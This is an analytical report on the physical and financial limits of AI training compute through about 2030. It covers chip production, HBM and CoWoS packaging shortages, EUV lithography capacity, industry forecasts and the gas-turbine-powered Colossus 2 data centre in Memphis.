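largest run = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The compute that data can support grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the data allows a run four times as large. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add another 400 trillion tokens, but guesses for how many text tokens an image is worth ranged from 2 to 290, which is why the estimated data limit spans more than three orders of magnitude. The estimate leaves out AI-generated text. Epoch AI thought using such text could remove the limit but would roughly double the compute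 needed.

Latency limits the size of a training run because some steps have to happen one after another. A model passes each batch of text through its layers in order, then passes corrections back, and can't start the next batch until it has finished. Epoch AI put the minimum delay within one server at about 120 microseconds per layer, so a model with 850 layers would need at least 0.1 seconds per batch. In nine months it could process about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. By the formula above, that would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Very large models have to spread each layer over many servers, which adds delay and lowers the limit. Larger batches would raise it, though increasing their size beyond a certain point adds little to what the model learns.

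Epoch AI concluded from the four limits together that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power the most likely constraint, followed by chip production. It took no position on whether anyone would pay for such a run, which it expected to require a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Chip production has grown at a rate in the upper part of the projected range. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, which means the number of dies has grown about 74% per year after dividing out the assumed 44% gain in chip speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series also reports that packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, limited chip production in 2025, as the 2024 study had projected.

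The industry forecasts that Epoch AI drew on did much worse. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% per year for five years, and AMD expected 70% per year for data-centre chips through 2027. Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024. Two years of growth would have taken it to $88 billion at TSMC's rate or $112 billion at AMD's. It reached $102.3 billion after one year, and Epoch AI gives $111.0 billion for the first three quarters of the next. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia is one seller and both forecasts concerned a whole market. But Nvidia had most of that market, and a change in its share could not explain such a large gap.

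The projection of 30 gigawatts for American AI data centres in 2030 also looks low. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If the United States has 72% of that, matching its share of AI compute since 2022, it already has more than 20 gigawatts. Estimates of present capacity differ a lot, and a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) used an American baseline of only 5 gigawatts. Even if American capacity was still 5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, growth of 43% per year would bring it to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

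Epoch AI's assumption that a developer could put 80% of its compute into a single training run now looks too generous. The paper with EPRI finds that AI power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the share is a third, the power available for one run falls from 8 gigawatts to 3.3, which is below the 6 gigawatts that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs. To support that run, American AI data centres would have to grow to about 55 gigawatts instead of 30.

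Training runs have kept up with the trend. The largest known run trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold growth from 2024 would have led to about 2 × 10²⁶ by then. From Grok 4, the largest run would have to grow about threefold per year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Developers publish little about how they train newer models, so it isn't clear whether growth has kept that pace.

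Epoch AI's later work has mostly supported the 2024 result. Its paper with EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a dataset of over 500 machines, extrapolates to a figure within that range. By June 2030, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts, contain 2 million chips and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found continued growth feasible. It listed a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

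By May 2026, though, Epoch AI was giving more weight to financial limits. Performance per dollar usually improves by 30% a year, so once the leading developers have taken up the world's spare compute, continued fourfold annual growth would require the industry's capital spending to roughly triple every year (4 ÷ 1.3), from a base near $1 trillion. Josh You of Epoch AI concluded that compute scaling is unsustainable unless the economy changes fundamentally.

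The two conclusions are compatible because a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP does not require the whole industry to keep growing fourfold. Epoch AI estimated that such a run takes almost 20 million H100e. If AI capital spending stays flat after 2026, the world will still have about 320 million H100e at the end of 2030, by the calculation in the previous section. A developer would need about 6% of that stock, a smaller share than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The chip supply therefore looks sufficient for the run even if spending stops growing. For larger runs, money is likely to matter as much as any of the four physical limits.

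### AI 2027: what the factories can make

AI 2027 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much compute those companies would have. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, about 2.25-fold per year. This supply forecast depends very little on the rest of the scenario, because Dean assumed that AI would help with chip design only in 2027, raising the average chip's performance per unit of silicon area from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100.

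The projected growth of 2.25-fold per year combines two annual rates, 1.35-fold for performance per unit area of silicon and 1.65-fold for the total area produced. Dean took the 1.35 from a historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin to have six times the 16-bit speed of an H100 on 2.4 times as much silicon, a 2.5-fold gain per unit area over three years, or 1.35-fold per year.

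Dean based the 1.65 on the part of production that he expected to limit supply most. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's output on its two most advanced processes in 2023, so he expected packaging and HBM, rather than wafers, to be the limit through 2027. He thought that manufacturers could double both each year, but that harder manufacturing, such as taller stacks of memory, would reduce that growth by a factor of about 1.2. After 2027, he expected a shortage of wafers to lower growth in production from 1.65 to about 1.25.

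The next table compares his figures with Epoch AI's counts. The forecast dates from April 2025, so its figures for 2023 and 2024 are estimates for past years. The Epoch AI figures for 2026 and 2027 are projections in which new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold per year.

| Year | New capacity, Dean (million H100e) | New capacity, Epoch AI | Stock at year end, Dean | Stock at year end, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
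| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 33 | 40 | 53 |
| 2027 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 136 |

The two sources define an H100-equivalent differently. Epoch AI compares chips' 8-bit speeds, while Dean uses total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format (about 15,800 for an H100). The two methods agree for most chips because halving the bits doubles the speed, so the product stays the same.

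Dean also counts only chips that score at least 4,000. Google's TPU v5e, at 0.2 H100e, scores about 3,100, so his count should exclude it, although it made up four fifths of the capacity Google added in 2023, by Epoch AI's count. Dean's definition is therefore narrower than Epoch AI's, but his estimate of the 2023 stock is two and a half times as large, so the definitions can't explain the gap.

Most of the gap comes from older chips and from Google. Dean's figures imply that 2 million H100e existed before 2023. Epoch AI's database has only 0.3 million from that time, because it begins in 2022 and covers just a few months of Google's chips for that year. For 2023, Dean estimates 1.2 million H100e from Nvidia, close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million. He attributes most of the remaining 0.8 million in his 2023 estimate to Google, for which Epoch AI now counts 0.2 million. Epoch AI's 2024 study put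 the world's stock at the start of that year at 1.5 to 3.5 million, so Dean's 4 million was also above that earlier range.

These old chips hardly affect the comparison after 2024. In 2025, the first year that tests the forecast, the industry sold about a fifth more new capacity than Dean expected. If every chip sold counts, the stock at the end of 2025 was 11% above his figure. If installation takes a quarter, about 16 million H100e were running by then, 11% below his figure. The forecast was about right for that year and has probably been too low since. On the extrapolation in the previous section, the stock passed 40 million by the end of September 2026, three months earlier than Dean forecast. It would reach his 100 million if new capacity in 2027 were only 1.4 times that of 2026.

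Dean's cost forecast was less accurate. He expected spending on AI data centres to be $600 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion a year later, but it is already approaching $1 trillion. The industry is getting about a third more new capacity than he forecast for about two thirds more money. Part of the difference may be timing, since companies pay for buildings before they fill them with chips. He also expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, half of Europe 2031's estimate. Europe 2031's figure, at 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips.

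Dean's forecast of who would use the compute has also held up so far. He expected OpenAI, his likely leader, to go from 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 11% of running chips at the end of 2025. Dean also expected the leading company to be using around 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's internal plans call for a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts that year.

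### Europe 2031: the same forecast, carried further

Europe 2031 extends Dean's work to 2031 and measures capacity in gigawatts instead of H100e. It attributes an estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030 to the AI Futures Project, but assumes slower growth because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It projects that growth in AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold per year today to 1.25-fold by 2031, when capacity reaches about 370 gigawatts, twelve times the capacity at the start of 2026. Even in that final year, the industry would add about 75 gigawatts, more than twice its total capacity at the start of 2026.

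Europe 2031's 1.25 is the growth rate of the total capacity in place, which can keep growing even when yearly production doesn't. Dean gave a similar rate for the years after 2027, but for the silicon area produced each year. With chips improving 1.35-fold per year, new capacity in H100e would still grow by about 1.7-fold per year.

Measuring compute in gigawatts is useful for planning power grids, but it leaves out improvements in the chips and overstates the share of countries with less efficient hardware. China has 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e. If chips' work per watt keeps growing by 28% a year, the historical rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study, the forecast's 370 gigawatts would run about 850 million H100e after five years. This is between the 320 million that flat spending would buy by the end of 2030 and the 1.1 billion that would exist if new capacity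 doubled each year. Epoch AI's 2024 study implies much less, around 385 million, if the 100 million H100e for its median training run are 26% of the world's stock.

Europe 2031 checks its total of 370 gigawatts against the number of EUV machines. It projects around 700 of them by 2031, which could in theory print enough chips between 2026 and 2031 for 780 to 870 gigawatts. Half of that would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, enough to meet the forecast. About 30 of the 370 gigawatts already exist, and printing the chips for the rest would take 39% to 44% of the machines' capacity over that period. Makers of phones and ordinary computers need the same machines and would have to lose much of that capacity to AI chips.

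## TSMC and the memory makers: how many AI chips can be built

The forecasts by Dean and Europe 2031 depend on how fast TSMC, ASML and the three HBM makers can expand production. Since 2024 the main shortage has moved from packaging to memory, and in 2026 logic wafers ran short as well.

### From a blank wafer to a tested chip

A chip begins as a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. TSMC coats the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shines light on it through a mask (a stencil of the circuit), etches or adds material, and repeats the cycle. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that TSMC's 3-nanometre process takes about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which need ASML's EUV machines. "3-nanometre" names a generation of technology, and lower numbers mean smaller transistors.

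The memory makers build HBM from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. They print DRAM dies on their own wafers and stack the dies 8 or 12 high. In the CoWoS step, TSMC then sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC makes interposers on wafers too, so the industry measures packaging capacity in CoWoS wafers per month. When a package fails, TSMC has to scrap the logic and memory in it.

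Testing, the last step, can limit output even when no parts are missing. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites supply-chain reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the older Hopper chips, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If each chip takes seven times as long to test, each machine can test only a seventh as many.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip's sale and starts packaging about eight weeks before. Adding capacity takes much longer. A new fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years, according to Patel, while Amazon has built a data centre in eight months. Packaging is easier to expand, but buyers of packaging equipment now wait at least seven to nine months (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Tom's Hardware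 reports waits of up to eight months for chipmaking tools generally, compared with three to six before.

### Packaging and memory, then logic

To find the scarcest part, Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip by the wafers, memory and packaging each one uses, then compared the totals with world supply. It first estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes). Its revised estimates are 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

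AI chips used a small share of logic wafers, so AI companies could grow by outbidding the phone and computer makers that used most of the wafers. CoWoS and HBM had almost no other buyers to outbid, so AI chip designers who needed more had to wait for new capacity.

The HBM share is weak evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by what the makers sold, and few companies other than AI chip designers buy HBM, so the share would be high even in a glut. The makers' order books are better evidence. All three had effectively sold out by May 2026, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). For CoWoS, Epoch AI compares use with capacity, so the share shows how much was left over. The four designers used 99% of capacity in the first quarter of 2025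 and about 85% for the rest of the year, after TSMC had expanded it.

Supplies of 3-nanometre wafers also ran short in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) attributes this largely to timing. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main accelerators to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time, and Nvidia also moved the ordinary processors and network chips in its racks. Phone and computer makers had mostly not yet moved on to the 2-nanometre process. Samsung and Intel could offer little relief, partly because chip designers settle most designs one to three years ahead (TrendForce, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, 2026).

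TSMC had also been slow to invest. Its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, and it is now short of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house its machines. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. These shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they include ordinary processors and network chips and leave out the 5-nanometre family, which Nvidia used for its 2025 chips. If 86% is about right, AI companies will soon be able to gain little more 3-nanometre capacity by outbidding phone makers.

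Higher prices will probably not hold the designers back. Epoch AI estimates that the four spent $52 billion on components in 2025, with 60% going to HBM and about $8.3 billion to CoWoS. The 20% increase in CoWoS prices that TSMC is reportedly considering would have added $1.7 billion, or 3%, to that total.

### The memory shortage

The memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Demand then rose because more AI chips were being built and each chip used more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as an H200. HBM also takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect that ratio to approach four with HBM4, which Rubin uses. The price of ordinary DRAM has risen so much that HBM is no longer clearly more profitable, so the makers have less reason to switch production to HBM.

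Patel expects no meaningful new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The closest thing to a forecast from the makers is secondhand. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company's largest leading-edge customers, who make both logic and memory, had concluded that demand for their products would exceed supply through at least 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

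Some memory for AI chips could come from production now used for phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. But the same wafers would hold only a third as many bits of HBM, or about 27% of the year's demand. The size of the fall is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis's base case was a decline of 10% to 15%, but Patel said in the same week that phone sales alone might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million.

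Dwarkesh Patel asked why designers don't accept slower answers and use ordinary DRAM, which yields three to four times as many bits per wafer as HBM. Ordinary DRAM would provide much less bandwidth, because only so many connections fit along the edge of a chip. One HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of edge delivers at most 0.13. By the speed rule from the first section, an accelerator with a twentieth of the bandwidth would generate text at about a twentieth of the speed unless its operator could process far more conversations together.

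### What the companies plan, and what the supply chain reports

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors on 15 October 2026 that the company's 2-nanometre capacity would more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). That should also ease the 3-nanometre shortage, since it lets phone makers move to 2-nanometre chips. TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way, including three for 3-nanometre chips. One in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027, and another there a year later.

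ASML (2026) expects to have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans 30% more for 2027, and is studying another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would mean 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. In October ASML said that even this would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to make more.

TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so the figures for packaging come from analysts and supply-chain sources.

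| Year | CoWoS wafers per month (supply-chain reports) | EUV machines per year (ASML) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 44 |
| 2026 | 106,000 | 65 |
| 2027 | 200,000 to 227,000 | 85 |
| 2028 | | 110 (under study) |

Reports on CoWoS change quickly. In April 2026 TrendForce expected capacity to grow by over 60% by 2027, but the industry estimates it cited in October imply growth of 114%. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but in September 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all still in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC has had trouble keeping up with demand, and its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said that by July its expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate.

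For logic chips, UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年* reports JPMorgan's forecast that TSMC will spend $90 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028. The bank expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers per month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual pace. It also finds that some customers are considering Intel and Samsung, but expects TSMC to stay about one process generation ahead.

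Intel is further along as a second source for packaging. Its EMIB method puts small silicon bridges into the base under the chips, so it needs no full-sized interposer. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that Amazon plans to use EMIB for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and that Google plans to use it for its ninth-generation TPU a year later. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor are taking on server processors that would otherwise compete for CoWoS capacity. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but production will not ramp up until the first half of 2028.

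### How many chips in 2027

The same UDN article gives a 2027 estimate by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and news outlet. It expects shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, and puts total demand from TSMC's CoWoS customers at 2.165 million wafers. The average follows directly:

26 million × 0.858 = 22.3 million chips

22.3 million ÷ 2.165 million wafers = 10.3 chips per wafer

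This is fewer than the size of today's chips would suggest. The two logic dies in a Blackwell package are each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print (26 by 33 millimetres), and its eight HBM stacks each measure about 11 by 11 millimetres. Together they cover about 2,700 square millimetres, and roughly 18 squares of that area fit on a wafer. Gaps and failed packages reduce the number, but probably not to as few as 10.

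Larger packages could explain part of the difference, since Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have four logic dies. Some CoWoS wafers also go to ordinary server processors such as AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, but DIGITIMES' published figures don't show how many. If these processors took a fifth of the wafers, each remaining wafer would yield 12.9 accelerators.

TSMC may not be able to make the 2.165 million wafers that customers want. If its capacity rises steadily through 2027 from 106,000 wafers per month to between 200,000 and 227,000, it will process 1.8 to 2.0 million, 8% to 15% short of demand. With the same mix of products, world shipments would then be about 23 to 24 million accelerators.

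Converting 26 million chips to H100e requires guessing which chips they are. DIGITIMES expects 54.6% of them, or 14.2 million, to use CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS that TSMC introduced for Blackwell. The table shows one case in which every chip equals a B300 and another in which the CoWoS-L chips are Rubins and the rest are smaller custom chips.

| Assumed chips | H100e per chip | Data-centre power per chip | Total H100e | Total power |
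|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million like the B300 | 2.5 | 2.8 kW | 65 million | 73 GW |
| 14.2 million Rubins and 11.8 million smaller chips | 5 and 2 | 2.8 kW and 1.5 kW | 95 million | 57 GW |

The 2.8 kilowatts for a B300 is twice the chip's own draw of 1.4 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's finding about data centres. Rubin's 5 H100e comes from Patel's figure of about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its power figure comes from two SemiAnalysis figures explained below. The values for the smaller chips are assumptions.

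If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry will sell 83 million H100e in 2027. That requires an average of 3.2 H100e per chip, which is plausible if Rubin sells well. Packaging could therefore support the current growth rate for another year. The new chips would need about twice as much power as all the world's AI data centres had at the start of 2026, so buyers may not be able to install them all on time.

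Logic and memory could also run short first. SemiAnalysis estimates that 109,000 3-nanometre wafers, a quarter of what phone makers use in 2026, would make about 700,000 Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 14.2 million Rubins would need 2.2 million wafers, far more than the 1.4 million that Epoch AI estimates the world made for all purposes in 2025.

But 6.4 per wafer looks low. About 64 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer, enough for 32 Rubins with two dies each. Epoch AI gives a typical yield of 50% to 85%, which leaves 16 to 27 working Rubins. The SemiAnalysis figure may include the 3-nanometre processors and switches that go with each GPU, but these may not explain the whole gap. At 16 to 27 Rubins per wafer, the 14.2 million would need fewer than 900,000 wafers, and logic would be much less of a constraint.

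The memory supply is less encouraging. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, enough for 15 million chips with 288 gigabytes each. Memory makers would have to supply about 70% more for 26 million such chips, mostly before their new fabs open. Smaller chips need less memory, but Rubin Ultra needs about four times as much as Rubin. If shipments in 2027 fall short of DIGITIMES' estimate, memory is a likely reason.

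### The lithography ceiling

Patel argues that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit will be the number of EUV machines, because ASML's output is the slowest part of the chain to expand. His estimate for 2030 follows.

1. One gigawatt of Rubin chips and their supporting equipment takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM.
2. The 3-nanometre wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million in all. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
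3. An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers per hour and runs 90% of the time, which makes about 590,000 exposures per year. A gigawatt therefore takes about 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
4. Chip makers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML was making about 70 per year and might reach 100 by 2030, for a total of roughly 700.
5. If AI got all of them, 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new chips per year.

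At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, 55,000 wafers make about 350,000 chips. Dividing the gigawatt among them gives 2.8 kilowatts per chip, which is the Rubin power figure in the table above.

The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, so buyers have good reason to pay ASML more to build extra machines. Patel argues that the machines are too complex for more money to raise output quickly. A laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times to produce the light, and a series of nearly perfect mirrors carries it to the wafer. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel guesses that it has fewer than a thousand highly specialised people doing this work. Because of earlier busts, suppliers also plan for less demand than their customers predict.

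Several of the inputs need correcting. The next table changes one at a time and keeps the others at Patel's values, without his rounding.

| Change | New AI chips per year |
|---|---|
| None | 210 GW |
| 755 to 865 machines instead of 700 | 220 to 260 GW |
| 150 wafers per hour instead of 75 | 410 GW |
| 20,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic per gigawatt instead of 55,000 | 320 GW |
| DRAM needs no EUV at all | 340 GW |
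| AI gets half of the machine time | 100 GW |

Under its new plans, ASML may make 110 machines in 2028, two years before Patel expected it to make 100. This hardly changes the ceiling, because the stock in 2030 includes machines from many earlier years. That stock would reach 755 machines if output stayed at 110 per year after 2028, or 865 if output kept growing by 30% per year.

The speed of the machines matters more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers per hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. Patel left out these improvements for simplicity. Older machines in the fleet are slower, and rated speeds are best cases. But chip makers can buy upgrades for machines they already own, so an average well above 75 wafers per hour by 2030 seems likely.

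The figure of 20,000 wafers assumes about 18 Rubins per wafer, which fits the size of the dies, and ignores the processors and switches, so it is an upper bound. The DRAM row is also an upper bound. Memory makers hope to produce 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells in layers on one die, by about the end of the decade. Each EUV exposure would then produce far more bits, but memory makers would have to refit their fabs first.

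Dwarkesh Patel suggested avoiding EUV. Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, as China's do, and Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as its 7-nanometre A100 in the same number format. Making modern designs on 7-nanometre wafers might add 50 to 100 gigawatts.

Dylan Patel replied that FLOP/s understate the difference, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Older processes fit less computation on each chip, so more data has to cross the slow links. As evidence, he cited a roughly twentyfold gap between Hopper and Blackwell at serving certain large models quickly. But he also noted that both generations use the same process node, so the gap came from better links and design rather than smaller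 transistors. Engineers could use some of those improvements in a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts that the industry may turn to older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough.

Most of these corrections raise the maximum, and only the share that goes to phones and computers lowers it. Funding may well limit AI before the supply of EUV machines does. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts per year would cost $10 trillion, ten times what the industry is spending on AI in 2026. Even 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion. A shortage of EUV machines would limit AI in 2030 only if spending had grown several-fold by then, or if chip makers had not built enough fabs to put the machines in.

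The ceiling is too low for the fastest extrapolation of chip sales. Two hundred gigawatts of Rubins would provide about 360 million H100e. If work per watt improves by 28% per year from 2026 to 2030, the same power would provide about 960 million. Growth of 2.5 times per year requires sales of 1.3 billion H100e in 2030, which is more than Patel's inputs allow even if phone production stops entirely. Doubling every year requires 530 million, which could fit under the ceiling.

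### Terafab

Elon Musk has proposed to escape these limits with Terafab, a chip factory in Texas. He wants it to process a million wafers per month, which Patel says no existing fab does. That would be nearly seven times the world's 3-nanometre output at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Musk also wants to put 100 gigawatts of AI chips per year into space by 2028 or 2029.

Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, and TSMC and the memory makers are short of cleanroom space in 2026 and 2027. He doubts that Musk could quickly develop a manufacturing process to use in it. Even Samsung and Intel have struggled to match TSMC in process development.

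Terafab would also have to buy its EUV machines from ASML. Making a million 3-nanometre wafers per month, with 20 exposures each, would require 240 million exposures per year. At Patel's working speed, that would take about 400 machines, more than six years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate. Even if every machine ran at its rated 230 wafers per hour for 90% of the time, Terafab would need about 130, or two years of output. Each machine Terafab bought would leave one fewer for TSMC or the memory makers, so Terafab could raise total production only while a shortage of buildings, rather than machines, is limiting it.

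The partnership under discussion fits that role. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was considering cooperating with Terafab, but only if TSMC ran any fab itself. Musk has said that TSMC might sublease part of the site, "but nothing more than that". TSMC would bring the manufacturing process that Terafab lacks, and could get a building sooner than it could construct one.

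## Colossus 2 and other gigawatt sites: electricity, construction and money

The accelerators that chip designers hope to ship in 2027 would need 57 to 73 gigawatts of data centres, by the estimate in the previous section. In late 2026 the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a little over one gigawatt. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), which shares it with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. SpaceXAI didn't wait for a utility to connect the site, so Colossus 2 shows how fast a rich company can build at this scale and the problems that result.

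### What counts as a gigawatt

Two figures for the same site's power can differ by more than a factor of two because they include different equipment. Chip power is the rated draw of the accelerators alone. Server power adds the ordinary processors, memory and network parts in the same machines, and IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment. Total site power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supplies. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power, then multiplies that by 1.2 for big cloud companies, or 1.4 for other owners, to get the site's total at peak.

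SpaceX, the parent company, reported in the filing for its share sale that the second group of chips at Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts of server power.

| Measure | Per GB300 | 110,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 1.4 kW | 154 MW |
| Server power | 2.0 kW | 220 MW |
| IT power | 2.3 kW | 251 MW |
| Total site power, at 1.4 times IT power | 3.2 kW | 351 MW |

A site's capacity in H100e is its total power divided by the power needed per chip, multiplied by the chip's H100e value. An H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts of total site power, judging by the Meta cluster in Epoch AI's four-limit study, and a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e.

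| Chip | Total site power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.7 kW | 590,000 | 590,000 |
| GB300, at 1.2 times IT power | 2.7 kW | 365,000 | 910,000 |
| GB300, at 1.4 times IT power | 3.2 kW | 313,000 | 780,000 |

### Building Colossus 2

SpaceXAI began with an existing warehouse and started clearing land next to it in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the first 110,000 chips were running in October 2025, another 110,000 by April 2026 and 220,000 more by mid-June. That brought the site to 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100e, less than 16 months after land clearing began. In Epoch AI's newest count, the site had reached 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e by the end of November.

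The June figure rests mostly on SpaceX's filing, but Epoch AI also checked it by counting cooling units and turbines in satellite images. It found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough electricity for about 900. The June figure may therefore be 5% to 10% too high, which is a small error by the standards of the field. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the usual accuracy as within a factor of 1.4, four times out of five.

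Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) quotes Musk as expecting about 1.2 million Blackwells at the site by the end of the year. If he meant packages, they would need around 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, twice what the site has. If he was counting dies, as Jensen Huang did, he meant 600,000 packages, or 1.5 million H100e, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's count for November.

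Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that the site would pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026. It passed that level between early April and mid-June instead, assuming total power is 1.4 times IT power.

### Sixty-nine turbines

Electricity was the main difficulty. Utilities had told Musk's team that power for its first Memphis site would take years, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the wait in some eastern American markets at more than five years. For Colossus 2, the company put gas turbines on the grounds of an old power plant in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border, and ran its own lines to the data centre. In May 2026 the site had no utility power. Its turbines, about 59 of them, had a capacity of 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand from 946 megawatts of IT power, so there was almost no spare capacity. By July there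 were 69 turbines, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*.

The turbines arrived quickly partly because they stood on trailers, so Mississippi's environmental regulator treated them as mobile equipment, exempt from air permits for up to a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, and SpaceXAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. On 30 October a federal judge let the case proceed and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the state's rules. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) notes that the court had not yet ruled on a preliminary injunction, which could shut the turbines down before a trial.

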